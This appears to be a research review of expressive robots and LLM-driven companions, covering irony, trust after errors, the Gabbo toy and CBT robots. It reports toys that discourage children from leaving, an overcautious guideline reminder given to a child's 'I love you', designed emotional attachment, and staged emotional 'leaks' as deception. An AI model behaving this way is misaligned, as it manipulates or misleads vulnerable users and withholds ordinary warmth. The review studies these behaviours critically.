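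Twelve people chatted with this robot and with an ordinary version. They rated the ironic robot as more ironic and more humorous, and seven preferred it, while four preferred the ordinary one. So a robot doesn't need a very expressive face to be ironic, at least if its words and voice help, though the experiment can't separate their effects from that of the wink. But the software made a reply ironic whenever its rules allowed, whether or not irony was appropriate. Ritschel and colleagues chose small talk for the test partly because irony would do little harm there. A language model that reads the conversation could judge when irony is appropriate, but 18 scenarios that all call for a mismatch can't show that it would.

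Yagi, Nakata and colleagues (2021) found in *Can an android's posture and movement discriminate against the ambiguous emotion* that viewers understood an android's ambiguous facial expression more clearly when posture and movement accompanied it. A robot with a limited face could perhaps soften a criticism by leaning in or tilting its head instead of smiling faintly.

However, in *Multimodal Integration of Emotional Signals from Voice, Body, and Context*, Tsiourti (2019) found that a Pepper robot seemed unintelligent or incapable of empathy when its emotional signals conflicted with each other or with the situation. People also found it less likeable and less believable. Those conflicts were not meant to express irony or tact, but a robot whose irony fails will look much the same to the person in front of it.

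Nikola, the android that Fujii and colleagues used, comes closest to what a live test would need. It has 35 actuators, and while it speaks, a live voice model picks from 75 categories of expression plus a neutral one. A second model separately estimates how the robot "internally" feels and how it should look. If the two estimates differ, the robot is in effect hiding or softening that feeling.

Fourteen people had short conversations with Nikola and afterwards marked each expression as strange or not. The talk was mostly casual and cheerful, so there was little occasion for Nikola's face to contradict its words, and the researchers suggest testing deliberate mismatches in a future experiment. People still seemed to react differently to expressions they found strange. Between half a second and one second after the command for such an expression, they spent a median of 1.6% of the time looking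 at Nikola's mouth, compared with 7.5% for expressions they found fitting. They also smiled slightly more at the strange ones. If the smiling result holds up in a larger study, a robot that treats smiles as approval could learn to repeat expressions that people find strange.

### More context, but fewer hidden feelings

Software that receives only a sentence tends to choose gestures that illustrate it. This applies to the Microsoft robot's gesture engine and to Anima, the modified Reachy Mini app. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella conclude that the component that chooses behaviour should receive the dialogue, the situation and the relationship as well as the sentence. Their earlier work, *Language Models with Body Language* (Torshizi, 2025), also uses context. It describes using GPT-4 to decide which gesture a speaker should make, given the speaker's role, while animation software produces the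 movement.

The model that writes the reply may already contain the necessary information. Liu and colleagues gave a small model 200 pairs of sentences in which someone says the same positive words, once sincerely in a good situation and once sarcastically in a bad one. On their pleasantness scale, which runs from −1 to 1, the sarcastic version scored 0.19 lower. This difference was measured inside the model and not shown on the robot's face, but it suggests that a face driven by the model's internal state could reflect sarcasm without a separate request. Mitigation would be harder, since the method can't yet soften what it shows.

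With full context, the model chose a mismatch almost as often as when the researchers told it to. The researchers see this as a reason to let the model decide for itself, without a separate program that first picks "sarcasm" or "leaking". This makes sense for a virtual patient, but for a robot in someone's home, a separate decision would let the designer rule out some kinds of mismatch altogether.

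The first possibility to rule out is leaking, where the body shows a feeling that the words hide. People tend to trust a leaked feeling more than a spoken one because they assume the speaker didn't choose to show it. When a robot says "I'm fine" and its face falls, the obvious conclusion is that it is sad. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) distinguishes two kinds of emotional deception, hiding a feeling one has and acting out a feeling one doesn't have. If the robot feels nothing, a staged leak acts out a feeling it doesn't have and makes it look as if the robot tried and failed to hide a real one.

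*Towards A Framework for Levels of Anthropomorphic Deception in Robots and AI* (Babel, Saunderson and Rismani, 2026) separates machines that claim emotions outright from machines that only imply a deeper inner life and leave users to fill in the rest. A leak fits better in the second group, since the robot never says that it is sad. This makes the leak harder to challenge, because a user can ask a robot whether it really missed them but may not think to question a glance at the floor.

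Children may be especially easy to mislead. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025) discusses a NAO robot used with autistic children and draws on the philosopher John Danaher's idea of superficial state deception, in which a robot suggests a capacity that it lacks. The paper generally treats this as less worrying than a robot that conceals what it can do, but warns that over many sessions a child may come to believe in a relationship that the robot can't have. Mismatch meant as irony may also work less well with autistic people. Ghanad Torshizi and Marsella cite research in which mismatched cues gave them a weaker impression of irony.

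The researchers warn that companies or political campaigns could use the technique to "manufacture apparent sincerity", and that users would have no way to know someone had designed the slip. A trainee counsellor knows that the virtual patient is an exercise and has come to practise on her hidden feelings, but someone living with a companion robot has not agreed to this. The robot's designers could leave leaking off the list of behaviours the model may choose, and the robot could still use the full conversation to deliver bad news gently or to joke with someone who enjoys it.

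## Pepper in conversation: how gestures change the reaction to mistakes

Gestures did not prevent people from losing trust in Pepper when it made mistakes in a study by Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026), *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*. The study compared a version of Pepper that moved as it talked with one that kept still, to test designers' common assumption that people trust a lifelike, expressive robot more and so forgive its mistakes. After a while, both versions began to interrupt people and reason badly, and trust in both fell. The researchers also argue that gestures make mistakes more damaging, but their evidence for that is weaker.

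### An animated Pepper and a still one

Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes* reports a study of fifty men, who each spent about two and a half hours in the laboratory. Half met a Pepper that made eye contact, gestured as it spoke, nodded, and murmured "uh-huh" while listening. The other half met a Pepper that said the same lines without moving. A hidden operator controlled both versions from a script, so no language model wrote the words.

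Because of the murmurs, the two versions differed in sound as well as movement, so the Pepper experiment can't separate the effect of the gestures from that of the murmurs. People can react differently to sound and movement. In *TANDE* (2026), an experiment with an on-screen avatar, 25 participants described the avatar's nodding positively, but opinions of its "mhm" sounds were mixed.

Each man interacted with Pepper three times. Each interaction began with four minutes of small talk about subjects such as travel or superpowers. He then imagined being stranded on a desert island and chose the most useful of three items, and Pepper argued for one he hadn't chosen. Finally, he ranked five paintings, heard Pepper's critique and could change his ranking.

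Pepper behaved well in the first two interactions. In the third, it made irrelevant remarks, defended its choices with illogical reasons, interrupted, and asked the man to repeat himself. These mistakes were social and logical, not emotional. The paper calls the error-free robot "congruent", meaning that its remarks made sense, whereas in the Furhat experiment the word meant that the robot's face fitted its words.

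### Four measures of trust

The researchers used four measures because people's answers to a questionnaire may not match what they do:

- **Brain activity.** A sensor on the forehead shone near-infrared light into the head and measured how much came back, which depends on the oxygen in the blood. Active brain tissue draws in more oxygen-rich blood. The method, functional near-infrared spectroscopy, works while people sit and talk, but it reaches only the front of the brain.
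- **Oxytocin.** The team took saliva at three points in the session to measure this hormone, which people often associate with love and bonding.
- **Reported trust.** Participants answered questions about trust and rapport after each interaction.
- **Influence.** The researchers used video recordings to count how often a participant changed a decision to match Pepper's suggestion.

*Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up* (Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues, 2026) describes the two brain regions the researchers watched most closely. The dorsolateral prefrontal cortex monitors uncertainty and broken expectations, and the medial prefrontal cortex helps people work out what someone else intends.

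### What the mistakes changed

| Measure | Expressive Pepper | Still Pepper |
|---|---|---|
| Reported trust | Fell | Fell |
| Influence on decisions | Fell | Fell |
| Prefrontal activity | Rose in both regions, which also began to work more closely together | No such pattern |
| Oxytocin | Rose, and higher levels went with lower trust | Accounts differ on whether it rose |
| Link between trust and influence | Lower trust predicted less influence | The reported chain from brain to behaviour did not appear |

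Influence fell by more than half once Pepper started making mistakes. The abstract gives no effect sizes for any result. The drop is also hard to interpret because Pepper's arguments in the third interaction were illogical. A man who ignored a bad argument for taking a useless item to a desert island may have been judging the argument rather than the robot. In a better test, Pepper would have made its mistakes first and then given good advice.

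The accounts disagree on whether trust fell further with the expressive robot. George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it* states that trust fell "faster and more dramatically" with that robot. Drexel University reports a sharp drop whether or not the robot was expressive. Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and influence in both cases, and that expressiveness changed how people's brains handled the errors. The abstract describes damage to trust that can be "disproportionate" but gives no figure.

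The two robots therefore differed most clearly in how the measures were connected. With the expressive Pepper, closer coupling between the two brain regions predicted higher oxytocin, higher oxytocin predicted lower trust, and lower trust predicted less influence. Krueger, one of the lead researchers, calls these analyses exploratory, meaning that later studies would need to confirm the patterns.

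With about 25 men per group, a pattern can easily appear in one group and not the other by chance. Suppose the correlation between trust and influence were 0.5 for the expressive robot and 0.1 for the still one. Only the first would be statistically significant, but a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in seven. A significant result in just one group doesn't show that the groups differ, so the researchers would need to test the difference directly.

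The mistakes also came last in every main session, when participants had been talking to a robot for a long time, so tiredness or boredom could have lowered trust in both versions. Topoglu and colleagues ran further analyses with a counterbalanced order and measures better separated in time. They describe the support from these as "small, directionally consistent", which is encouraging but not strong.

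### Why this doesn't show suspicion

Ayaz and colleagues conclude that oxytocin "was tracking with suspicion, not affection". In the scientific abstract, they more cautiously call the pattern "consistent with" a vigilance response. Neither saliva nor blood oxygen measures suspicion directly, and both change for many reasons.

Some evidence supports the idea that people treated the moving robot more like a person. *Going Beyond the “Synthetic Method”* describes a brain-imaging study in which people played stone-paper-scissors. Their medial prefrontal cortex responded less when they believed they were playing a robot than when they believed they were playing a human. A stronger response to an animated Pepper could therefore mean that people saw it as more like a person, but it could also reflect mental effort or surprise. People may also have watched the moving robot more closely and noticed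 more of its mistakes.

The lead researcher's later experiments make it harder to interpret prefrontal activity as a warning signal. In *Multimodal neurocognitive and neurohormonal assessment of human behavior during naturalistic human-robot interactions* (Topoglu, 2026), people did mental tasks together with a robot, and the error-free version produced more prefrontal activity and more trust. Harder physical tasks also raised prefrontal activity. In a third, four-day experiment, people who had started with the reliable robot showed lower activity when they switched to the one that made mistakes. Topoglu concludes that the signal depends on context. It may reflect engagement in a shared task and attention to errors in a conversation.

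Oxytocin is just as ambiguous. *A wearable soft robot that can alleviate the pain and fear* cites research that links it to both stress and contact between infants and caregivers. In *Touching the social robot PARO reduces pain perception and salivary oxytocin levels*, oxytocin fell in people who spent time with PARO, a robot shaped like a baby seal. Those with lower levels at the end were more willing to meet PARO again. The paper suggests that people arrived tense, partly because the laboratory was new to them, and that PARO relaxed them.

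Stress could explain the Pepper result too, since being interrupted repeatedly is unpleasant. The unfamiliar laboratory is a less likely explanation, because participants had already had two interactions there when the mistakes began. To separate suspicion from annoyance, the researchers could have asked participants whether they thought Pepper was trying to mislead them, and measured a second stress hormone such as cortisol.

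The participants were also all young men, and the study used only one type of robot. Ayaz owns a minor share in the company that makes the brain sensors.

### People can like a robot they don't rely on

Some earlier experiments seem to contradict the Pepper study. In *Believing in BERT* (Hamacher, Bianchi-Berthouze and colleagues, 2016), people made omelettes with the help of a humanoid robot. They preferred a personable robot that made more errors to an efficient one that didn't communicate, even though the task took considerably longer with it. The workshop report *Working with troubles and failures in conversation between humans and robots* describes another study in which people liked a deliberately faulty robot better than a flawless one.

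But liking a robot is different from taking its advice. People can find a clumsy assistant endearing when its mistakes do no more than delay an omelette. Hamacher and colleagues also suggest that people may lie to avoid hurting a human-like robot's feelings, which is a good reason to count changed decisions as well as survey answers.

Other ways of making a robot seem social have not made up for its errors either. In *Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023), 51 people worked with an industrial robot that failed. Describing the robot in human-like terms made no difference to their general trust in it. *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reaches the conclusion stated in its title.

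An apology after the mistake may help more. Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics*, had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on tasks modelled on construction work. When the robot failed, it showed a sad face, apologized and asked for a second chance. This restored 44% of the lost trust in a delivery task and 38% in an information task. People recovered more confidence in how the robot communicated than in its competence, which seems sensible, since an apology doesn't make a robot better at its tasks. The robot showed the sad face and apologized together, so it is unclear how much the face contributed.

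### Similar mistakes by robots with language models

Pepper's scripted mistakes are realistic. *ERR@HRI 2.0 Challenge* (Cao, Parreira and colleagues, 2025) describes almost 16 hours of conversation between 42 people and either a social robot or a smart speaker, both run by language models. Human coders marked 414 errors, such as interrupting the person, not answering, or replying inappropriately. The social robot made 158 of these in 3 hours and 44 minutes, or about one every 85 seconds. Users visibly tried to correct or interrupt the devices 224 times.

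Two recent experiments varied expressive behaviour on robots with language models, though neither included planned mistakes. In *A Robot That Listens*, Tran, Cha and Jeong (2025) used Furhat to ask 60 people increasingly personal questions, with 20 people assigned to each of three versions. The first version only asked the questions. The second also reacted while the person spoke, with a sound such as "oh no..." and a matching expression, based on GPT-4o's reading of the person's words. The third did the same and then gave a sympathetic reply written by GPT-4o.

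The reactions alone made people's faces much more expressive. The median engagement score, out of 100, rose from 17 to 44, and was 43 when the robot also replied to what people said. People felt more listened to only with these replies. Trust ratings did not differ detectably between the versions (p = 0.309).

In interviews, people who had talked to the third version were more forgiving of badly timed reactions and pauses. One found the pauses acceptable "because the responses were really amazing". A participant who had talked to the second version called its comments awkward and thought it wasn't paying attention. This suggests that good answers made people more forgiving, and that sounds and expressions alone did not. The evidence comes only from interviews, but it fits the finding that nodding did little to soften reactions to Pepper's mistakes.

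In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) tested two versions of Misty II, a small robot that ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Twenty-nine people worked with it to solve a mystery about a missing robot. The responsive version offered help and encouragement when it detected frustration, while the neutral one mostly waited for questions. The model picked an expression from a fixed set at each turn in both versions, and the responsive version also gave listening cues.

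The main analysis left out five sessions in which speech recognition failed in more than 60% of the exchanges. Among the other 24 people, the responsive robot scored 67 out of 100 on one trust scale, compared with 39 for the neutral robot, and 77 compared with 59 on another. When the researchers included the five sessions, the estimated advantage shrank to about 7 points on each scale and was no longer clearly distinguishable from zero.

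The responsive robot seems to lose its appeal when it can't understand people, but the evidence is weak. Only two of the failed sessions involved this robot. Its advantage is estimated to shrink as communication gets worse, but the margin of error is wide enough that the advantage might instead grow.

The responsive robot also gave helpful guidance in 84% of exchanges, compared with 68% for the neutral one, and contributed more reasoning. People may have trusted it more because it was more useful. Heron and Lau acknowledge that they changed several behaviours at once, so the result can't be credited specifically to the robot's expressions.

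### What applies to a robot with a language model

A robot that uses a language model will probably lose people's trust if it interrupts them or argues badly, even if it nods. Participants in the Pepper study did not know about the operator, so they were reacting to what the robot said and did, regardless of what produced the words. Developers should therefore stop a robot from talking over people before they add more gestures.

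The Pepper study does not clearly show that gestures increased the loss of trust, and its gestures came from a controlled performance, so it isn't fair to conclude that such a robot would be better off standing still. A model that writes its own gestures, as in the experiment by Lee and colleagues, can also produce movements that look wrong.

People also may not notice a language model's mistakes. Pepper's mistakes were blatant, but a model can be wrong in fluent, sensible-sounding sentences. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants adjusted their reliance on a model's advice when they learned the correct answers. Without that feedback, a model that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded them as often as one that had been right. People might therefore keep trusting a robot that politely gives bad advice.

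Emotional mistakes are even harder to compare. The motionless Pepper could make every mistake in the script because they all involved what it said and when. But a motionless robot can't make the mistake of dancing while someone talks about a death.

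## Gabbo: a talking toy answers a sad child

Gabbo is a soft toy that talks through a language model. Restin (2026), in *Cambridge study suggests GenAI toys offer toddlers too little emotional support*, compares its appearance to a blue Game Boy with legs. Gabbo doesn't gesture, so its body can't contradict its words, and any emotional mismatch is between its reply and the child's feelings. In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson of the University of Cambridge published a report, *AI in the Early Years*, that includes observations of children aged three to five playing with Gabbo. When one child said he was sad, the toy told him that it was happy.

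The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* describes a year-long project. The researchers surveyed early-years educators, then ran focus groups and workshops with early-years practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo at children's centres in London, then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the conversation. The project focused on areas with high levels of disadvantage. *The New Wild West of AI Kids' Toys* dates the play sessions to spring 2025, so Gabbo and the model behind it may have changed since.

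The researchers had little earlier work to build on. *A scoping review of children's play with GenAI toys* found seven relevant studies among 346 results from four databases, and almost no evidence on how the toys affect young children. Spichak (2026), in *Policymakers and Researchers Zero In on the Impact of AI Toys*, reports that all seven studies appeared between 2019 and 2022 and cites an estimate that companies sold 22 million AI toys in 2025.

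### "I'm sad"

A three-year-old boy told Gabbo, "I'm sad." It answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what to talk about next. The researchers found that the toy had misheard him as saying "you're sad", according to Dezeen's *AI toys could stunt emotional development of young children, study warns*.

Gabbo's reply would make sense if someone had told the toy that it was sad, so the first fault was in recognizing the boy's words. His tone of voice might have exposed the error, if it reached the language model. In *AI-Powered Toys Spark Child 'Psychological Safety' Concerns*, Sim describes Gabbo's software as a voice-activated chatbot developed by OpenAI, which could mean either a live voice model or a chain that passes on only a transcript.

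Mishearing may not have been the only fault. "Happy little bot" and "keep the fun going" sound like the result of a persona prompt instructing the model to stay cheerful and keep the conversation moving. This is a guess from the wording, but a second study of toys from the same company, Curio, lends it some support. In October 2025, Dangol, Wolfe and colleagues watched eight children aged 6 to 11 play with Gabbo and two other Curio toys (*Toys that listen, talk, and play*, 2026). The three toys have different characters but the same core conversational abilities.

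When a boy said, "I'm smarter than you," the toy agreed that he was really smart. It had evidently heard him correctly, so a toy can give a cheerful reply that misses the point without mishearing. When other children called the toys ugly or dumb, the toys stayed friendly and often apologised. These examples involve teasing rather than sadness, though, and Gabbo might respond much better to "I'm sad" if it heard the words correctly.

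Curio could easily find the cause by giving the model the typed words "I'm sad" a hundred times, with the toy's normal system prompt, and counting the comforting replies. If nearly all were comforting, speech recognition caused the problem. If many were cheerful, the persona contributed too, and a better microphone wouldn't solve the problem.

A toy can also make a mishearing matter less by replying with a question. "Are you feeling sad?" is a decent answer to both "I'm sad" and "you're sad", and it gives a small child a second chance to be understood. A designer could have the toy ask a question like this whenever the transcript contains a word for an unhappy feeling.

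The researchers note that Gabbo's reply may have signalled to the boy that his sadness was unimportant. This is a reasonable interpretation of the words, but it isn't a measurement of their effect on him. Goodacre worries more broadly that children may take their feelings to a toy instead of a grown-up and get comfort from neither. Adults were nearby during the study, but a child alone in a bedroom would have only the toy's reply.

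### "I love you"

A five-year-old girl cuddled Gabbo and told it she loved it. The toy answered, "As a friendly reminder, please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided," and asked her how she wanted to proceed.

None of the published accounts mentions a mishearing this time. The persona, on the other hand, seems to have disappeared, since a happy little bot would hardly talk about adhering to guidelines. The sentence reads like a safety message for adults. It could have come from at least three places:

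- **A separate filter.** Software may have classed the girl's words as romantic and replaced the model's answer with a stock sentence. A filter that checks only text can't tell a cuddle from a sexual advance.
- **The system prompt.** Curio may have told the model to avoid romantic talk, and the model may have recited the rule instead of simply following it. The phrase "guidelines provided" could well refer to such a prompt.
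- **The model's training.** The model may have learned to turn away declarations of love from anyone, whatever the toy's instructions.

Restin attributes the reply to a "child-appropriate" filter in OpenAI's model but cites no evidence. Gibson told Dezeen it was "perhaps" overcompensation. Repeating the girl's words to the toy would also help identify the cause. Identical replies would suggest a stock sentence, which someone could rewrite for a child in a few minutes. If the wording varied, the model was probably composing the reminder itself, and Curio would have to change the prompt and test it again.

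The Cambridge report criticises the reminder for using language unsuited to children and for not explaining why the subject was off limits. Gibson doesn't think a toy should tell a child that it loves them. It could instead call the remark sweet, say "I'm just a toy and a bot", explain that it doesn't have feelings like the child's, and offer a hug. This reply accepts the girl's affection and is honest about what the toy is. Gibson adds that families would need to try it out, which is sensible because a three-year-old may notice only the offer of a hug.

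Other toys have the opposite problem and show too much affection. Common Sense Media (2026), an American organisation that reviews media and technology for families, tested Curio's Grem and two toys from other makers, Bondu and Miko 3. Such toys may tell children that they "love" them, remember past conversations and ask about their daily lives, according to Education Week's *'Dangerous, Manipulative Tendencies'* (2026). Common Sense Media concludes that the makers deliberately use design features to create emotional attachment. Tests of a toy can't reveal its maker's motives, but a memory for past conversations has to be designed into it deliberately.

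Telling a child "I love you too" is probably a worse error than reminding the child about guidelines. A parent who overhears the reminder will know at once that something is wrong, but the declaration of love would please almost everyone in the room, and a young child could believe it for a long time.

### Bedtime and an imaginary present

The children hugged and kissed Gabbo, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. *A super-duper awesome pet*, a paper on the play sessions, reports that they were also curious about what the toy could perceive. Goodacre stresses that all this may simply reflect a vivid imagination, as it might with an ordinary teddy bear.

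Gabbo responded poorly to pretend play. When a three-year-old gave it a pretend present, it said, "I can't open the present," and changed the subject. When a child tried to put it to bed, it said it didn't sleep. According to Restin, it added that it never got tired and was always ready for more fun.

Gabbo did better in a spaceship race with the girl who had said she loved the toy. Gabbo began the countdown with "Three", she continued with "Two, one," and it finished with "Blast off!" The countdown needed only words, while for the present and the bedtime game the toy had to pretend that it had hands or could get sleepy.

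The bad replies may come from a sensible rule that the model must never claim human abilities. That rule will produce honest answers about love, but it may also produce "I can't open the present". A child who hands over an imaginary present normally knows that the box isn't there, so the toy can pretend to unwrap it without deceiving anyone. But a child who says "I love you" may well mean it and want a true answer. A system prompt could include examples of both situations.

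A toy can also be truthful without ending the game. When a girl in the study by Dangol and colleagues asked Grem whether it liked swimming, the toy said it couldn't swim but added, "if I could, I'd love swimming at a cozy and beautiful beach".

Gabbo also had trouble with turn-taking. It didn't listen while speaking, so children couldn't interrupt it, and it cut in when they paused for only a second. Hugging Face's robot waits about a second too, but three-year-olds pause more in mid-sentence than adults do. Gabbo also mistook parents' voices for the child's, which made it hard for families to play with it together. It failed to respond to some apparently important statements about feelings, and several children became visibly frustrated when it didn't seem to listen.

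The researchers kept the study small so that they could observe details a larger one might miss. One recorded case shows that a toy on sale can brush off a sad child, but 14 sessions are too few to establish how often this happens. If one child in 14 received such a reply, the 95% confidence interval for the share among similar children would run from under 1% to about a third. The share of children is also the wrong measure, because Gabbo can fail in this way only when a child mentions being sad. A useful rate would be the proportion of times the toy responded badly when a child told it about a feeling.

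The sessions can't show lasting effects either, and the paper on them calls for studies that follow children over time. In Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), R.J. Cross of the US PIRG Education Fund, an American consumer group, argues that nobody will know all the long-term effects until the first generation raised with AI companions has grown up. Cross may be right, but a study lasting a year or two could still detect some of them.

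### When a child wants to stop

A child who puts a toy to bed may be playing or may be trying to end the conversation. One boy in the study by Dangol and colleagues told his toy, "Go to bed," then asked whether it could go to bed "for like two seconds". It kept suggesting things to do. The correct command was "go to sleep", and the boy and his partner shut the toy down only with an adult's help. He complained that it "didn't listen to me like 26 million times".

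Here the toy missed the command rather than pleading with him to stay, as some toys do. For *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a PIRG report, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) tested four talking toys: Kumma, Grok, Robot MINI and Miko 3. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys sometimes discouraged them from leaving. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* describes a PIRG follow-up from that December, which warns that toys can express "disappointment when you try to leave".

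The testers were adults, so the results don't show whether children stay longer when the toy objects to their leaving. The behaviour is still hard to defend, because the toy acts upset when it probably can't feel upset, and a young child may feel responsible. PIRG asks what the emotional relationship is for, and a toy that objects when a child goes to dinner suggests that it is for keeping the child playing. When a child says they have to go, the toy should say goodbye and stop talking.

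### What parents and educators hoped for

Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children develop communication skills. Some parents were enthusiastic, including one who said, "If it's sold, I want to buy it." Others worried about what the toy recorded and where the recordings went.

*Is it a friend, or is it a robot?*, a paper on the survey, focus groups and workshop, reports that people in the early-years sector could see a role for the toys in language but considered friendship inappropriate. One practitioner feared that children would become attached to a toy that "they think loves them back, but doesn't". People in the sector also worried that only wealthier families could afford any benefits. In the survey, 69% of practitioners said that the sector needed more guidance, and nearly half didn't know where to find reliable information on AI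 safety for young children.

Language practice and friendship may be hard to separate in a product. A child gets more practice from a toy they enjoy talking to, and children told Gabbo they loved it after a short play session. A designer can at least keep the toy from encouraging the idea that it is a friend, for example by removing lines in which it calls itself one.

### Recommendations for toy makers

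Goodacre and Gibson urge manufacturers to test toys with children and consult safeguarding specialists before release. They also recommend clearer privacy policies and safety labels, and limits on how far a toy may encourage children to befriend or confide in it. Goodacre told Spichak that the packaging should list the toy's language model, training data and guardrails, much as food packaging lists nutrients. Parents could learn from such a label which model the toy uses but not how it responds to a sad child, so results from a standard set of test remarks would be more useful to them.

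Gibson wants designers to ask how a child would play with a parent or sibling using the toy, and how the toy could respond better to a child's emotional tone. Responding to tone is difficult for a toy that works from a transcript.

The Childhood Trust's *Calls for safety standards in AI toys and a growing digital divide* lists the report's recommendations for each group, including that companies supplying language models should give access only to developers who demonstrate ethical design principles. This could work faster than persuading toy makers one at a time, because a supplier can cut off a careless customer. Cross complains that some AI companies say their chatbots aren't for children but let toy makers use them anyway.

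Dangol and colleagues add that children should be able to interrupt or end a conversation easily. They also want toys to give social feedback when a child is cruel, since constant warmth may teach children that any behavior is acceptable. The evidence for this is thin, and an ordinary doll doesn't object to insults either. They ask whether a toy might "signal discomfort", but the toy would then be faking another feeling. It could set a limit without claiming to be hurt, for example by saying that it doesn't play games with name-calling.

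In November 2025, before the Cambridge report appeared, Curio answered criticism from advocacy groups by saying that it had "meticulously designed" guardrails, according to Newser's *AI Toys Are Unsafe for Kids, Advocacy Groups Say*. In a later post that cites the study by Dangol and colleagues, Curio accepts that design choices matter more for these toys than for one that sits on a shelf. It advises parents to watch how their child uses the toy and to have an honest conversation if something feels wrong.

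This is fair advice, but a parent can't rewrite the system prompt, and a three-year-old may not report that a toy ignored his feelings. Curio's app keeps logs of conversations, but if they contain what the toy heard rather than what the child said, a parent would read "you're sad" followed by a cheerful denial and see nothing wrong. The Cambridge researchers recommend keeping the toy in a shared room and playing with it together, so an adult can hear the child's own words.

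## Robots offered as emotional support

Children happened to confide in the toy Gabbo, but some robots are made for that purpose. One is a small crocheted robot that led university students in California through therapy exercises. Researchers found that students who filled in worksheets instead did at least as well over two weeks. Another is the U1, a lifelike humanoid that a Chinese company launched as a companion in June 2026. The company has announced thousands of orders but no trial results.

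### A therapy exercise led by a robot

Cognitive behavioural therapy teaches people to notice and change unhelpful habits of thought and behaviour. Therapists often set homework, such as writing down a worrying thought and the evidence against it, and many patients don't do it. Kian, Zong and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Powered Socially Assistive Robot-Delivered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises*, tested whether a robot would help. They divided 42 students into three groups, who did the exercises with a robot, with a text chatbot or on a worksheet. Everyone had to do an exercise a day for eight days and could carry on for another seven. Thirty-eight students finished, 14 of them in the robot group.

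The robot, Blossom, costs about $450 to build, including its small computer. While it waited, its head rose and fell slowly, as if breathing, to encourage the student to breathe slowly too. While it spoke, its head tilted from side to side. Students typed to the robot because the seven speech recognisers the team tried worked poorly with the range of accents on campus.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5 generated the words for both the robot and the chatbot, but it didn't control Blossom's movements, which were the same whether the student mentioned an essay or a panic attack. Blossom therefore couldn't start dancing while offering condolences, as Reachy Mini might, but it also couldn't use its movements to express sympathy.

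The system prompts were two or three sentences long. Each described a CBT technique and gave the model a role, such as "You are a therapist who uses cognitive restructuring to help your patient". Cognitive restructuring means finding the distortion in a thought and challenging it with evidence. The team also tried adding sample conversations, but GPT-3.5 kept repeating wording from the samples whatever the student was talking about.

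To protect the students, the team excluded anyone whose score on a standard questionnaire indicated moderately severe or severe depression. Before a student saw a reply, the system sent a separate request to GPT-3.5 to check whether the reply was "problematic", and the website showed a helpline number at the end of every session. Two clinicians later read about a tenth of the transcripts and judged that the model kept to the spirit of the exercises, though it often departed from the set steps to explain something or build rapport.

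### The worksheets did best over two weeks

| Group | Distress on day 1 | Average fall by day 15 | Days out of 8 with a significant drop in anxiety | Optional days used, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 67.4 | 8.8 (p = 0.042) | 5 | 2.1 |
| Chatbot | 53.5 | 1.7 (not significant) | 2 | 3.7 |
| Worksheet | 64.1 | 17.8 (p = 0.002) | 0 | 1.1 |

The distress score comes from a 45-question survey of symptoms, on which lower is better. (The chatbot's 1.7 is the midpoint of the published confidence interval.)

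Kian and colleagues tested whether distress fell within each group, but not whether the groups differed from each other. Judging from the published figures, a gap as large as the 7 points between robot and chatbot would arise by chance about one time in three, and one as large as the worksheets' 9-point lead over the robot about one time in seven. Because every group did exercises, the trial can't show how much the students would have improved without any. It ran in the last two weeks of the semester, when stress can change quickly for reasons unrelated to therapy.

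The robot's results look strongest for anxiety, which students reported just before and just after each session. But on the first day the robot group began much more anxious than the chatbot group, at 66 points compared with 47, and in interviews more of them recalled being nervous beforehand. Some of their relief may have come from finding that talking to a robot wasn't so bad.

For a fairer comparison, the team also fitted a statistical model that adjusted for how anxious each student was beforehand. Compared with a worksheet, anxiety after a session was 6.3 points lower with the robot and 6.7 points lower with the text chatbot, so the robot had no advantage over the chatbot on this measure.

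The robot and the chatbot both helped more when students were usually more anxious. Kian and colleagues suggest that worksheets may suit people with below-average anxiety, but in their model, worksheets beat the robot only for people at least 14 points below average. A few of the daily figures are also inconsistent. For the chatbot's first day, the published averages differ by 2.1 points, which is outside the confidence interval given for that difference (2.6 to 9.3).

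Students liked the robot, regardless of its effect on their scores. One called it "like a friend or a pet", whereas a student in the chatbot group said, "There is nobody there." The robot group was also less critical of the language model's faults, though one student in it complained that "it always suggested to calm down". Blossom spoke aloud and the chatbot didn't, so the robot's voice may explain these responses as much as its body does. The team suggests adding a talking chatbot to a future trial.

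This is an early result from a small group and an old model. The paper's original title was a question about whether such a robot could deliver therapy "effectively and safely". By the 2026 version, the team had dropped both words and was calling the study exploratory.

### Students opened up more to the robot

A follow-up study, *Engagement and Disclosures in LLM-Powered Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Exercises* (Kian, Zong and colleagues, 2025), analysed what students had typed to the robot and the chatbot. The group sizes, schedule and payment match those of the earlier trial, so the study appears to use the same students rather than being an independent replication.

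Four trained undergraduates rated how much each reply revealed the writer's opinions, judgments and emotions. In the robot group, the share of highly revealing replies rose from 27% on the first day to 42% on the last. In the chatbot group, it fell from 20% to 12%. The difference between the trends was significant (p = 0.01), but the comparison uses only two of the fifteen days, and Blossom's voice could again explain the difference. The researchers found no such difference for plain personal facts.

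The students who opened up more to the robot did not recover detectably better than those who typed to the chatbot. Therapists still have good reason to value this openness, since patients who talk honestly about their feelings tend to do better.

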